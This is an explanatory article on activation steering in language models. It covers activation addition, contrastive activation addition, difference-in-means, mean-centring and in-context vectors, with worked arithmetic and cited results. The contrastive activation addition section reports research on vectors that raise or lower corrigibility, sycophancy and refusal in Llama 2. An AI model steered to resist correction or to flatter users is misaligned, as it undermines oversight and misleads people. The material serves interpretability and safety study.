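# In-context vectors and activation addition: steering language models without retraining

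## What does it mean to steer a language model by adding a vector?

Activation steering changes what a language model writes by adding a vector, which is a list of numbers, to the model's intermediate results partway through its computation. It doesn't change the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that are fixed in training and determine how the model predicts the next piece of a text. Depending on the vector, the output can become friendlier, less toxic, or more focused on a topic such as weddings. Two methods for making such a vector date from 2023. Activation addition takes the difference between the model's internal states on two contrasting prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate". The in-context vector method derives the vector from worked examples that a user would otherwise put in the prompt.

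### Inside a transformer

Almost every current language model is a transformer. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words), looks up a starting vector for each token, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. A token's vector at a given layer is called its hidden state, or activation. A hidden state is a list of 768 numbers in the smallest version of OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2, which has 117 million weights, and 1,600 numbers in GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion weights.

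In each layer, attention heads copy information from one token's hidden state into another's, so the state for "it" can include information about the noun "it" refers to. A feed-forward network then processes each token's state separately. The 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 has 32 layers with 32 heads each. After the last layer, the model compares the final token's hidden state with a stored vector for every token in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities for the next token.

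A layer adds its output to the hidden state instead of overwriting it, and a steering vector is added in the same way. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, write each new hidden state as the sum of the old one, the output of the feed-forward network, and the outputs of the attention heads. This running sum is called the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a channel through which all the layers communicate, where whatever one layer adds stays unless a later layer removes it. When a steering vector is added, later layers receive only the sum, with nothing to mark which part the model computed and which part came from outside.

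### Demonstrations in the prompt

An older way to change a model's behaviour without changing its weights is to write a different prompt. For example, the prompt "hot → cold, tall → short, early → late, wet →" contains three demonstrations, each an input with its desired output, followed by a query. A capable model continues with "dry", although the prompt never mentions opposites. Inferring a task from demonstrations in the prompt is called in-context learning.

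Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, studied the ability in the 175-billion-parameter model GPT-3. They compared prompts with only an instruction (zero-shot), with one demonstration (one-shot) and with as many demonstrations as would fit in the context window (few-shot). On TriviaQA, GPT-3 scored 64.3% zero-shot, 68.0% one-shot and 71.2% few-shot, with no change to its weights. They left open whether the model learns a task from the prompt or recognises one from its training.

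Demonstrations take up space in the prompt and must be included again with every new query. GPT-3's context window held 2,048 tokens, which in practice fit 10 to 100 demonstrations. The in-context vector is meant to preserve the demonstrations' effect without keeping them in the prompt.

### The operation

Activation addition and the in-context vector share one basic step:

h′ = h + c·v

Here h is the hidden state of one token at one layer, v is the steering vector, which has as many entries as h, and c is a number that sets the steering strength. The result h′ replaces h, and the model continues its computation from h′. A negative c moves h in the opposite direction. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) likewise defines a steering vector as a direction that shifts the output towards some behaviour when scaled and added to an activation. A hidden state can also be edited in other ways,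 such as multiplying it by a matrix first, but *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (2025) lists plain addition as the most popular.

Suppose hidden states had only two entries. A cheerful text gives the state (3, 1) and a gloomy one gives (1, 2). Subtracting the gloomy state from the cheerful one gives v = (2, −1). If a new prompt has the hidden state h = (1, 3) and c = 1, the steered state is h + cv = (1, 3) + (2, −1) = (3, 2).

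To see how that affects word probabilities, suppose also that this is the last layer and that the vocabulary has only two words, "good", with the stored vector (1, 0), and "bad", with the stored vector (0, 1). A word's score is the dot product of its vector with the hidden state, which is the sum of the products of their matching entries. The word's probability is proportional to e raised to that score.

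| c | h′ | Score of "good" | Score of "bad" | Probability of "good" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | (−1, 4) | −1 | 4 | 0.7% |
| 0 | (1, 3) | 1 | 3 | 12% |
| 1 | (3, 2) | 3 | 2 | 73% |
| 2 | (5, 1) | 5 | 1 | 98% |

Each increase of 1 in c moves the gap between the scores by 3. c can be any number, but c = 20 gives (41, −17), a state quite unlike the ones the model produces on ordinary text. In a real model, the vector is usually added well before the last layer, and the remaining layers transform the sum in ways that can't be predicted with a short calculation.

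### Why a direction might carry a meaning

The linear representation hypothesis is the usual explanation for why the difference between two hidden states should correspond to a concept like "cheerfulness". According to this hypothesis, a model represents concepts as directions in the space of its hidden states, so moving a state along a direction changes the matching concept. The hypothesis has not been established, and people disagree about exactly what it means.

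The famous example of adding and subtracting word vectors is older than transformers. Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues (2013), in *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*, learned a vector for each word from a large body of text and reported that "King" minus "Man" plus "Woman" lands closest to "Queen", so the step from man to woman resembled the step from king to queen. However, the search excludes the words in the question, so it can't return "King" even when that is the nearest vector. On the full test of about 19,500 such puzzles, one of their two new designs correctly answered 55% of the questions about meaning and 59% of those about grammar. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, add that the accuracy of GloVe, another set of word vectors, fell from a reported 75% on analogy tests to under 30% on a larger benchmark.

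In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) distinguish several claims that had all been called the linear representation hypothesis. One is that pairs like king and queen differ along a shared direction. Another is that a simple linear formula can detect a concept in a hidden state. Steering requires a further claim, that adding a vector changes the concept and leaves other concepts alone.

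Their argument uses the same arithmetic as the toy example. The log odds of "queen" against "king" equal the dot product of the hidden state with the difference between the two words' vectors. Adding c·v to the hidden state therefore shifts the log odds by c times the dot product of v with that difference. If all male–female word pairs differ in about the same direction, one vector shifts the log odds for all of them together. If the dot product of v with the English–French difference is zero, adding v doesn't change the language of the output. Park and colleagues found shared directions in LLaMA-2 7B for a variety of concepts.

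The proof covers only the last layer, though, where a single multiplication turns the hidden state into word scores. Lee and colleagues point out that experiments tend to find the clearest linear structure and the most effective steering in the middle layers, and that nobody has fully explained why. The argument also requires pairs of prompts that differ only in the target concept, such as "He is the monarch of England" and "She is the monarch of England". Park and colleagues acknowledge that such pairs are difficult to find in practice.

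*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) concludes that there is "not one hypothesis but a family". The strong version, that every concept a network uses is a direction, has counterexamples. GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B, for instance, represent the days of the week in a circle. The weak version, that some concepts are directions, is almost impossible to refute, because a counterexample only rules out one concept. Lee and colleagues want researchers to specify the model, layer, concept and test data for each claim, since the result can depend on how the concept is defined. In a small transformer that plays the board game Othello, a linear formula was 62 to 75% accurate at identifying whether a square held a black or a white piece, but 99% accurate at identifying whether the piece belonged to the player to move or to the opponent.

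Directions between words can't fully explain how adding a vector steers a model. The offset from "hot" to "cold" is the reverse of the offset from "cold" to "hot", so no single offset can produce both antonyms. Yet Todd and colleagues got GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, to produce antonyms by adding one vector about a third of the way up its layers. They infer that such a vector triggers further computation in the later layers.

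Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) write in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* that it is still "unclear precisely why" steering works. In practice, people try a vector in a given model to see whether it works.

### What "training-free" means

Neural networks are usually trained by gradient descent, which repeatedly computes what small change to each adjustable number would reduce some measure of error, then makes those changes. A steering method is training-free if it updates neither the weights nor the vector in this way. It may still need example texts and a search for a good layer and strength. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), who introduced activation addition in *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*, stress that the method involves no optimisation, though they do tune both the layer and the strength c.

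By this definition, activation addition and the in-context vector method are training-free, because they compute their vectors from forward passes, which are ordinary runs of the model over text. Both methods record the hidden states from these runs and combine them by subtraction, averaging or other linear algebra.

A separate family of methods keeps the model's weights frozen but uses gradient descent to find the vector, or a slightly richer edit to the hidden states, so these methods are not training-free. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) places ReFT, LoFiT and JoLA in this family. All three train their edits on the same objective as fine-tuning.

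Fine-tuning changes the weights by continuing training on new examples. Brown and colleagues say it usually takes thousands to hundreds of thousands of them. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that uses fewer computing resources and trains a small correction to the weights.

Steering is closer to changing weights than it sounds. A typical step inside a layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix W and adds a constant vector b, the bias. *Why Steering Works* (2026) treats steering as a change to b alone, whereas LoRA changes W and ordinary fine-tuning changes both. If the same c·v is added at every token, one could store the steered model as an edited model with a new bias. Activation addition adds its vector at only some token positions, so the equivalence is looser there. A more consistent difference between steering and changing weights is how people obtain the values of the vector or the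 new weights.

### How the methods appeared, and their names

The term "steering vector" comes from Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022), in *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*. They tested whether adding a vector could make a frozen 117-million-parameter GPT-2 reproduce a chosen sentence word for word. Gradient descent reliably found such vectors. Vectors added in the middle of the network, at layer 6 or 7 of 12, scored above 99 out of 100 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with the target text. The score was 34 at the embedding layer, before any processing, and 7 just before the output.

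Subramani and colleagues then averaged the vectors of 100 positive review sentences and those of 100 negative ones, subtracted one average from the other, and used the difference to flip the sentiment of new sentences. At strength 1.5, "the desserts were very bland" became "the desserts were very tasty". In the opposite direction at the same strength, "the taste is excellent!" became "the taste is bitter and bitter taste is bitter taste is bitter". The change in sentiment is the target effect, which the vector was meant to have, and the broken sentence is a side effect.

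Several methods that needed no gradient search appeared within a few months in 2023. Activation addition, which kept the subtraction, came first. In October, *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* (Hendel, Geva and Globerson, 2023) and Todd and colleagues' paper on function vectors each reported that a single vector can carry a task from a prompt's demonstrations. Liu and colleagues followed in November with the in-context vector. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) treats the three demonstration-based methods as concurrent work.

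Researchers use these terms inconsistently. In *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022), a "task vector" is the difference between a model's weights before and after fine-tuning. Hendel and colleagues later gave the term another meaning, and they acknowledge in a footnote that they are overloading it. Bigelow and colleagues use "contrastive activation addition" for the protocol of two different papers. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) reserves "activation addition" for a single contrast pair (two texts, one that shows the property in question and one that doesn't) and uses "contrastive activation addition" for many pairs. "Representation engineering" sometimes means the whole field and sometimes one algorithm within it.

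From here on, "steering vector" covers any vector that someone adds to hidden states during generation to change the output. "Difference in means", or DiffMean, is the average activation on positive examples minus the average on negative ones. The other names have these meanings:

| Name | Where the vector comes from | What happens during generation |
|---|---|---|
| Activation addition (ActAdd) | The difference between the activations of two contrasting prompts | Addition at one layer |
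| Contrastive activation addition (CAA) | The average of that difference over many contrast pairs | Addition at one layer |
| In-context vector (ICV) | Activation differences within demonstration pairs | Addition at all layers |
| Task vector | A hidden state from a prompt with demonstrations | Replacement of the state at the same layer in a prompt without them |
| Function vector (FV) | The summed average outputs of the attention heads that carry a demonstrated task | Addition, usually at one layer |

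## How does activation addition work?

In activation addition, as Turner and colleagues designed it, the user chooses a contrast pair of short prompts, a layer and a number. The prompt p₊ shows the property the user wants more of, and p₋ either shows the opposite or is neutral, such as a blank space when p₊ is "weddings".

### The algorithm

1. Pad the shorter prompt with spaces on the right until both have the same number of tokens. GPT-2 splits "Hate" into "H" and "ate" but keeps "Love" whole, so "Love" gets one space.
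2. Run the model on each prompt and record the hidden state of every token just before layer l.
3. Subtract the two sets of states, position by position: v = h₊ − h₋.
4. Multiply v by the strength c.
5. Run the model on the user's prompt as far as layer l, and add c·v to the hidden states there, starting from the front of the prompt.
6. Let the remaining layers run as usual and generate text.

Strictly speaking, v is a row of vectors, one for each token of the padded prompts. Its first entry is always zero because GPT-2's software puts the same marker token at the start of every prompt, and the model computes each token's state only from that token and the ones before it. The marker's state is therefore the same in both runs and cancels in the subtraction.

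Changing the states at the first few tokens can affect the whole continuation because attention heads above layer l copy information from those states into later ones. Turner and colleagues found that adding the vector further along the prompt steers more strongly, but that adding it at the last token reliably breaks the syntax. They suspect this happens because the model cannot integrate the addition through its usual attention processing. In their experiments, they always add the vector starting at the front of the prompt.

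Without steering, GPT-2 XL continued the prompt "I went up to my friend and said" with the narrator apologising to the friend for being unable to help. When steered with a pair of sentences, one about talking about weddings constantly and the other about not doing so, it continued the same prompt by introducing an episode of something called "Wedding Season".

### An example with one number per token

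Turner and colleagues illustrate the method with invented numbers and an imaginary model whose hidden states each hold one number instead of GPT-2 XL's 1,600. The user's prompt is "I love dogs", p₊ is "wedding", p₋ is empty, l is 6 and c is 1.

| State just before layer 6 | Marker | First word | Second word | Third word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I love dogs" | −10 | 20 | 35 | 5 |
| "wedding" | −10 | 36 | | |
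| Steered "I love dogs" | −20 | 56 | 35 | 5 |

The state for "I" rises from 20 to 20 + 36 = 56. With c = 2, it would be 20 + 72 = 92. The states for "love" and "dogs" are still 35 and 5 at this layer. But later layers use the changed state for "I" when they compute the state for "dogs", so after the last layer the number for "dogs" is 15 instead of 12.

Unlike the algorithm, the example has no second run to subtract, so the marker's state changes too. With a real p₋, the second marker would also have the state −10, so the marker in "I love dogs" would stay at −10.

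In the real GPT-2 XL, the topic is spread across many of the vector's 1,600 entries. Turner and colleagues added only the first part of the wedding vector, at layer 6 with c = 4, and then gradually included more entries. Across six prompts, the number of wedding words rose fairly smoothly as they did so. For one prompt, however, the first 1,120 entries produced more wedding words than all 1,600, which their hypothesis about the smooth rise doesn't explain.

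### Choosing the layer and the strength

The user has to choose l and c, and there is no formula for either. To see how much the layer matters, Turner and colleagues added the vector for "weddings" minus a blank, with c = 1, before each layer of GPT-2 XL in turn. They counted how many continuations of "I went up to my friend and said" contained wedding-related words such as "bride" or "honeymoon". The vector worked at the first layer, worked best at layer 6, and became less effective after that. At layer 6, over 90% of the continuations contained such a word, compared with about 2% for the unsteered model.

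Layer 6 is early in a 48-layer model, but Turner and colleagues write that middle layers are generally the most effective. Their other vectors suggest that the best layer depends on the content. "Love" minus "Hate" also works best at layer 6, but they added "Anger" minus "Calm" at layer 20 and, at layer 23, a vector that makes the model produce conspiracy theories. They describe the conspiracy vector as more abstract.

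Counting keywords is a lenient test, since a text can mention a bride without making sense. Another experiment used GPT-3.5 to judge whether continuations of "Did you know that" were about a target topic. Single-word vectors with c = 2 raised the share of relevant texts by 5 to 20% on every topic except art. The prompt, strength and topics differ from those in the wedding test, so the results aren't directly comparable, but the smaller increase here is probably a better guide to how an untuned vector performs.

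For most of their examples, Turner and colleagues ran a simple grid search, usually with the coefficient c between 3 and 20 and the layer l between 6 and 24. They report that settings carry over fairly well between vectors of similar abstractness in the same model, so a user doesn't need a full search for each new vector.

At layer 20 with c = 10, the "Anger" minus "Calm" vector is nearly ten times as long as the hidden state it is added to. Each layer first rescales its input to a standard size, a step called layer normalisation, so the relative sizes of the vector and the hidden state matter more than the length of their sum. Turner and colleagues estimate that the steering vector makes up about 90% of the sum at the positions where it is added. In the prompt "I think you're", the addition therefore nearly overwrites the first words. Nothing is added directly to the later tokens, which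 may partly explain why the text stays coherent.

A random vector of the same length doesn't have the same effect as the anger vector. When Turner and colleagues added a random vector matched to the anger vector's length at c = 1, the text changed little. At the length for c = 10, the text changed noticeably but stayed about as coherent. Over dozens of prompts, random vectors changed the next-token probabilities more than the anger vector did. The anger in the steered text therefore comes from the vector's direction, not from the size of the disturbance.

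### Vectors that don't work

Adding "Love" without subtracting "Hate" did little. GPT-2 XL continued "I hate you because" with "you're a jerk" and worse. But this test used layer 10 (with c = 3), which isn't the layer where the love vector works best, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the subtraction. Turner and colleagues still report that adding p₊ alone is generally less effective. They recommend repeated spaces as a neutral p₋ because the end-of-text marker works notably poorly.

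If c is too large, the output becomes incoherent. With the two sentences about talking about weddings, layer 20 and c = 100, the output was still about weddings but no longer made sense: "I don't know what i n the being of it."

An if-then instruction also failed. In p₊, the speaker said that they follow the word "goose" with "AAAAHHHH", and p₋ was "I can say goose". When the resulting vector was added to a passage about birds in New York's parks, the model wrote broken sentences about dying instead of "AAAAHHHH".

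Some vectors also don't work in another model. A vector made by subtracting the activations for "The Eiffel Tower is in France" from those for "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" led GPT-2 XL to write that the tower's visitors go to the Vatican. With the same prompts, layer and strength, the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 1 still wrote that they go to Paris. The anger vector didn't work in that model either.

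### Is it only a hidden prompt?

One of the stranger outputs suggests that activation addition may just insert extra words into the prompt, so that the model continues from "wedding love you because" instead of "I love you because". Turner and colleagues subtracted "I talk about people getting hurt" from "I NEVER talk about people getting hurt" and applied the result to a story in which a rock flies towards a child. The continuation said that the rock "was never talked about", so words from the steering prompt seem to have ended up in the story.

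One argument that activation addition differs from prompting is that tokens are discrete. At the word "I", you can add three times the vector for "wedding" to the hidden state and subtract three times the vector for a blank, but a prompt can't contain such a combination of tokens. This shows that the two operations differ in principle, but the model might still respond to them in the same way.

Turner and colleagues tested how much of the anger vector's effect comes from the words alone. They subtracted the embedding of "Calm" (the starting vector that the model looks up for the word) from that of "Anger", multiplied the difference by 10, and added the result at layer 20. If the words alone were enough, the text should have turned angry. The normal anger vector made GPT-2 XL continue "I think you're" with a string of obscene insults. With the embeddings, the model wrote "a little bit of a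 liar" and then remarked on never having had to pay for anything. States recorded just before layer 2 and added at layer 20 had an intermediate effect, producing some insulting continuations and some friendly ones.

They conclude that most of the processing that turns the word "Anger" into something that can steer happens before layer 20. They base this on a small number of samples judged by eye. Early states are also much smaller than those at layer 20, so their weaker effect may be partly due to size. The experiment counts against the idea that the vector is a raw word inserted into the middle of the network. It does not count against the idea that the vector's effect resembles that of a processed prompt, because a word in an ordinary prompt passes through the same early layers.

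A second experiment compared the vector with a real prompt. It used perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts a text: e raised to the average negative log probability per token. Lower is better. Turner and colleagues measured GPT-2 XL's perplexity on sentences from web pages, once with the "weddings" vector and once with the word "weddings" placed in front of each sentence. Dividing by the perplexity of the unmodified model gives these ratios:

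| Sentences | Vector added | Word in front |
|---|---|---|
| About weddings | 0.875 | 0.890 |
| About other things | 0.994 | 1.132 |

On wedding text, the two interventions lower perplexity by similar amounts, 12.5% and 11%. On other text, putting the word in front raises perplexity by 13%, while adding the vector barely changes it. So the model doesn't treat the vector like the word at the start of the text. However, few people would prompt a model with only "weddings", and a sensible instruction might raise perplexity less on unrelated text. The experiment tests whether the two interventions are equivalent and provides little evidence about which is the better way to control a model.

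The vector's effect on individual words was also fairly specific. Over 500 documents, "bride" became about five times as likely on average, and "wedding", "married" and "dress" also rose. So did "OG" and "08", which have no obvious connection with weddings. Turner and colleagues guess that the model stores these tokens in directions that overlap with the wedding words. They then used "Love" minus "Hate" to make larger models less toxic and more positive, and tested whether steering preserves a model's factual knowledge.

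### Averaging over many pairs

"Love" and "Hate" differ in spelling, number of tokens, and the phrases in which they usually occur, as well as in sentiment. Subtracting the activations of one from those of the other keeps all of these differences. A user can try several pairs and discard the bad ones, but this doesn't remove the irrelevant differences from the vector a good pair produces.

Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, address this by averaging over hundreds of pairs. (The conference version lists the first author under another surname, so later papers often cite the work as Rimsky, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024).) They found single-pair activation addition inconsistent across behaviours and sensitive to the choice of prompt. Their method, CAA, starts from multiple-choice questions. One of them asks the model to agree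 to a change that would make it talk less formally and use more slang. Answer A consents to the change and answer B refuses. The behaviour here is corrigibility, a willingness to let people correct or modify the system, so the positive text is the question followed by "(A" and the negative text is the same question followed by "(B". The two texts differ in a single token. The researchers run the model on both, record the hidden state at the answer letter, and subtract. For n questions, the steering vector at a given layer is

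v = (1/n) Σ [a(qᵢ, positive answer) − a(qᵢ, negative answer)]

where a(·) is the hidden state at the letter.

The state at the answer letter can reflect more than the letter itself, because the model computes it from the question and both answers too. When Panickssery and colleagues had the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat continue after a letter they had chosen, the model usually went on to justify that answer, even where it would normally have disagreed. Recording the state at the letter therefore captures the model when it is about to produce the behaviour or its opposite.

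Averaging the differences keeps what the pairs share and tends to shrink the rest. The difference for pair i can be written as f + rᵢ, where f is common to all pairs and rᵢ is peculiar to pair i. The average is then f plus the average of the rᵢ. For example, if four pairs give the differences (2, 3), (1, −2), (3, 1) and (2, −2), their average is (2, 0). The first entry is positive in every pair, so it remains, while the positive and negative values of the second cancel. If the rᵢ are independent and centred on zero, the length of their average shrinks roughly as 1/√n, where n is the number of pairs, so 400 pairs reduce it to about a twentieth of its typical size in a single pair.

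Averaging removes only differences that vary from pair to pair. The difference between the answer letters has to be removed this way, because Panickssery and colleagues found that hidden states always separate by whether the letter is A or B. If the positive answer is A in half of the questions and B in the other half, this difference is added as often as it is subtracted, so it cancels in the average. If the positive answer were always A, the difference would become part of f, no matter how many pairs were used.

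They made vectors for seven behaviours in this way, using 290 pairs for corrigibility, 408 for refusing requests, and 1,000 each for hallucination and sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. Then they tested the vectors at every layer, with multipliers of −1 and 1, on 50 held-out questions per behaviour. The effect was largest around layer 13 of 32 in the 7-billion-parameter model, and usually at layer 14 or 15 in the 13-billion-parameter model. They compared all layers at the same strength, but hidden states grow larger from layer to layer, so adjusting the strength for each layer might have changed the ranking.

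In the 13-billion-parameter model at layer 13, adding the corrigibility vector raised the average probability of the corrigible answer from 0.57 to 0.83, and subtracting it lowered the probability to 0.45. Subtracting the sycophancy vector lowered the sycophancy score from 0.63 to 0.56, but adding it also lowered the score, to 0.60.

The vectors also work on free-form answers, although they come from multiple-choice questions. When asked about eating only dessert at every meal, the 7-billion-parameter model called it "a great idea" with the sycophancy vector at a multiplier of 2, and recommended a balanced diet at −2. GPT-4 and human readers both judged the text to be worse at larger multipliers, so Panickssery and colleagues limited the range.

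A vector can also work at layers other than the one it came from. Vectors from layer 13 of the 7-billion-parameter model still steered it when the researchers added them at other layers, and they had a larger effect at some earlier layers than at layer 13. The effect dropped steeply around layer 17. Panickssery and colleagues suggest that by then the model has already used the relevant information for further processing, so it's too late to change it.

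### Difference in means without pairs

The average of the differences equals the difference of the averages:

(1/n) Σ (aᵢ⁺ − aᵢ⁻) = (1/n) Σ aᵢ⁺ − (1/n) Σ aᵢ⁻

CAA's vector is therefore a difference in means, or DiffMean, and calculating it doesn't require matching each positive text with a negative one. Pairing still matters because it puts the same questions in both averages, so the subject matter cancels exactly. If the texts on each side are unrelated, it cancels only approximately, and only if both sides cover similar subjects.

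Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) use the unpaired form in *AXBENCH*, a benchmark of steering methods, on two of Google's Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters. For each of 500 concepts, they take 72 positive and 72 negative examples. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini writes the positive responses, with instructions to include the concept. The model they plan to steer writes the negative ones, without such instructions. They then average the hidden states of all tokens in each set and subtract the negative average from the positive one.

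This can produce vectors for hundreds of concepts automatically, but the positive and negative examples differ in ways that CAA's questions avoid. Different models wrote the two sets, so the vector may include some of the difference in style between GPT-4o mini and Gemma. For a programming concept, the positive examples answer coding instructions, while 70% of the negative ones answer ordinary text instructions, so the vector can represent code in general as well as the concept.

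Wu and colleagues also set the direction and strength separately. They scale each vector w to length 1 and replace h with h + αw. To set α, they find the largest dot product between w and any hidden state in a set of test texts, then multiply it by a steering factor. They try 14 factors for each concept, choose the best one on half of their ten test instructions, and score it on the other half. DiffMean did much worse than prompting on this benchmark.

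### Mean-centring

Some properties have no clear opposite. A user who wants to turn a story into fantasy can collect fantasy stories, but it isn't obvious what to subtract. In *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring*, Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues (2023) subtract the average activation on a sample of general training text.

Their reasoning starts from the observation that hidden states don't scatter evenly around zero. They share a large offset in one direction, whatever the text is about. Jorgensen and colleagues write the hidden state of token i in the target texts as

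xᵢ = αᵢf + b + nᵢ

where f is the direction of the wanted property, αᵢ is how strongly it appears at that token, b is the shared offset, and nᵢ is everything else. If the nᵢ are independent and centred on zero, averaging over many tokens removes them and leaves αf + b, where α is the average of the αᵢ. The average over general training text is approximately b. Subtracting it leaves a multiple of f:

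v = mean(target texts) − mean(training texts) ≈ αf

This is again a difference in means, with ordinary text as the negative side.

The offset can be large enough to hide the property. Jorgensen and colleagues averaged GPT-2 XL's states at layer 29 over fantasy, science fiction and sports stories, then found the vocabulary words closest to each average. Without centring, all three genres gave the same five words, including "unthinkable", "enormous" and "massive". After centring, fantasy gave "enchanted" and "magical", science fiction gave "interstellar", and sports gave "victorious".

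The same offset may explain why "Love" works poorly alone. The hidden states of "Love" and "Hate" both contain b, so subtracting one from the other removes b without any need to estimate it. Jorgensen and colleagues propose that activation addition may implicitly centre its vectors this way, though they haven't tested it directly.

Centring also improved vectors for simple tasks such as naming a country's capital. At layer 15 of GPT-J, average accuracy over six tasks rose from 29.2% to 45.7%. But centring didn't help at every layer, and the size of the offset didn't predict where it would help, so the offset probably doesn't fully explain the improvement. Centring also doesn't remove anything else that the target texts have in common. If all the fantasy stories are short and written in the past tense, v will partly reflect their length and tense too.

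### Which tokens each variant changes

All of these methods add a vector at one layer, but they record and change the states of different tokens.

| Method | States that go into the vector | States that change |
|---|---|---|
| Activation addition | Every token of the two padded prompts, kept separate by position | The first few tokens of the user's prompt |
| CAA | The answer letter in each pair | Every token after the user's prompt |
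| DiffMean in AxBench | All tokens of the positive and negative examples | Each token |
| Mean-centring | All tokens of the target texts and a sample of training text | The final token |

Activation addition adds its vector only at the start of the text, and attention carries the effect to later tokens. CAA adds its vector at each new token, which sustains the effect throughout a long answer but also disturbs every state the model uses to generate text. Panickssery and colleagues think this limits how strong the vector can be before the text gets worse, and suggest that changing fewer, better-chosen tokens might steer the model more for the same loss of quality.

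Papers that use CAA can differ in where they add the vector. *Steering Llama 2* doesn't add it to the tokens of the user's prompt, while *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* (2025), which applies CAA to the 7-, 13- and 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 models, adds it at every token position. A multiplier of 1 is therefore a different intervention in each paper.

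## How is an in-context vector made and applied?

An in-context vector, like a CAA vector, comes from the differences between the hidden states of paired texts. Each pair is a demonstration, such as a rude sentence x and its polite version y. The method reduces the differences to a single direction instead of averaging them.

### The procedure

Brumley, Kwon and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing Bottom-Up and Top-Down Steering Approaches on In-Context Learning Tasks*, reproduced Sheng Liu and colleagues' 2023 method on Llama 2. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Fractional Reasoning via Latent Steering Vectors Improves Inference Time Compute*, reused it with a few changes. Their descriptions give these steps:

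1. Collect k pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ). Brumley and colleagues began with five pairs and later searched for the best number for each task.
2. Run the model on xᵢ and on yᵢ separately, and record the hidden state of the last token, which can reflect the whole text, at every layer.
3. Subtract one from the other: dᵢ = h(yᵢ) − h(xᵢ).
4. Find the direction v that best fits all the differences, which is their first principal direction.
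5. Add c·v to the hidden states at every layer and every token position.

None of these steps uses in-context learning, despite the method's name. Each text goes through the model alone, unlike the prompts used to make task vectors and function vectors. The vector therefore records how outputs differ from inputs.

The formula in *Fractional Reasoning* joins the states from all layers into one long list, which has 131,072 entries for a model with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per state. It finds one direction for the whole list, and each layer receives its own piece of that direction. Layers with larger differences influence the direction more and tend to receive pieces with larger magnitudes. A later method for image models instead calculates a separate direction for each layer.

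Brumley and colleagues tried adding the vector at only one, two or four middle layers of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat, and it always steered less well than when added at all 32. But at the same strength, a vector added at four layers also changes the states less in total, so adding it at many layers may help partly because the intervention is stronger. Using more layers takes little extra time. In *EasySteer*, Xu, Mei and colleagues (2025) generated batches of short outputs with a 1.5-billion-parameter model at 10,248 tokens per second without steering, 9,194 with a vector at one layer, and 8,991 with vectors at all 28.

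### What the principal direction keeps

If u is a vector of length 1, the dot product u · dᵢ measures how far the difference dᵢ extends along u. The first principal direction is the u that makes the sum of the squares of these dot products as large as possible:

v = the unit vector u that maximises Σ (u · dᵢ)²

Suppose three pairs give the differences (2, 0.5), (2, −0.5) and (2, 0). For u = (1, 0), the dot products are 2, 2 and 2, and their squares add up to 12. For u = (0, 1), the dot products are 0.5, −0.5 and 0, and their squares add up to 0.5. No other direction gives a sum larger than 12, so v = (1, 0). The mean of the differences is (2, 0), which points the same way.

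Principal component analysis (PCA) usually centres the data first by subtracting the mean, which leaves (0, 0.5), (0, −0.5) and (0, 0). Now u = (1, 0) scores 0 and u = (0, 1) scores 0.5, so the first principal component is (0, 1).

The uncentred vector captures what the pairs have in common, which is what the user wants. Centring removes that shared part, so the centred vector captures how the pairs differ. If each pair contains a rude sentence and its polite version, the centred vector might separate requests from complaints and have nothing to do with politeness. The formula in *Fractional Reasoning* doesn't centre the differences, but a standard PCA routine does, so running the same differences through one could produce a very different vector.

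*PCA, SVD, and Centering of Data* (2023) includes a proof that the first principal directions of centred and uncentred data coincide when the centred one is parallel to the mean. It also mentions a "folk theorem" that the uncentred direction almost equals the direction of the mean when the mean is large. In that case, an in-context vector points almost the same way as a difference in means.

The sign of the direction needs a separate rule. Squaring removes minus signs, so (1, 0) and (−1, 0) both score 12 and the calculation can return either. With the wrong one, a vector for politeness would make the text ruder. A simple solution is to reverse v if its dot product with the mean difference is negative. This doesn't work for the centred direction in the example, because the dot product of (0, 1) with (2, 0) is zero.

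The principal direction also has length 1 however large the differences were, so c has no natural starting value. The mean difference does have a natural scale, since adding it once moves an average input state to the average output state. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes a construction that deals with both problems. It centres the differences, aligns the signs of the leading directions, combines them, and gives the result the same length as the mean difference.

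Even without centring, the principal direction can miss what the pairs share. If two differences are (1, 3) and (1, −3), their mean is (1, 0), but their squared components add up to 2 along (1, 0) and 18 along (0, 1), so the principal direction is (0, 1). A large difference that changes sign from pair to pair cancels in the mean but still adds to the sum of squares. The difference between the answer letters in CAA's multiple-choice pairs changes sign this way. The in-context vector works best when the wanted difference is consistent and larger than the others.

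Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, argue for using the mean difference. They prove that adding it brings the negative states closer to their positive partners, measured by average squared distance, than adding any other fixed vector. In their tests at layer 13 of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat, the mean also did better than the first principal component of the differences on all seven behaviours tested. For corrigibility, the average probability of the desired answer was 86% with the mean and 64% with the principal component.

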